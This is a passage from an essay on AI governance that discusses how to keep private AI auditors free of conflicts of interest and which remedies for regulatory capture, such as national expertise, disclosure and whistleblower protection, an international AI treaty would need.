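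Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke because auditors don't agree on what to measure, but the conflict of interest is the same. A government that licensed private AI regulators should therefore assign them to companies and pay them from a common fund. This would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark value, though the regulators could still compete for licences.

#### Which of these a treaty would need

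A treaty would need public expertise more than any other remedy for capture. Even the MIRI agreement, which has international inspectors at training sites, requires each member to have a national agency that can recognise and punish forbidden research. Under the conditional treaty, national governments would have to stop a company's training themselves. A country would also need a law that let officials stop the training without waiting for a long court case to end.

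Disclosure comes next, because other members need to know whether a government is protecting its companies. Whistleblower protection would help when officials and companies both prefer to keep quiet. The MIRI agreement would cancel confidentiality contracts that stop people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to those who had to flee. Independent funding for outside researchers would give members another source of evidence, although a treaty could begin without it.

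A treaty could work with one national regulator or several, and with or without private regulators. The United States could build up its expertise and disclosure rules now, whether or not it supports global governance.
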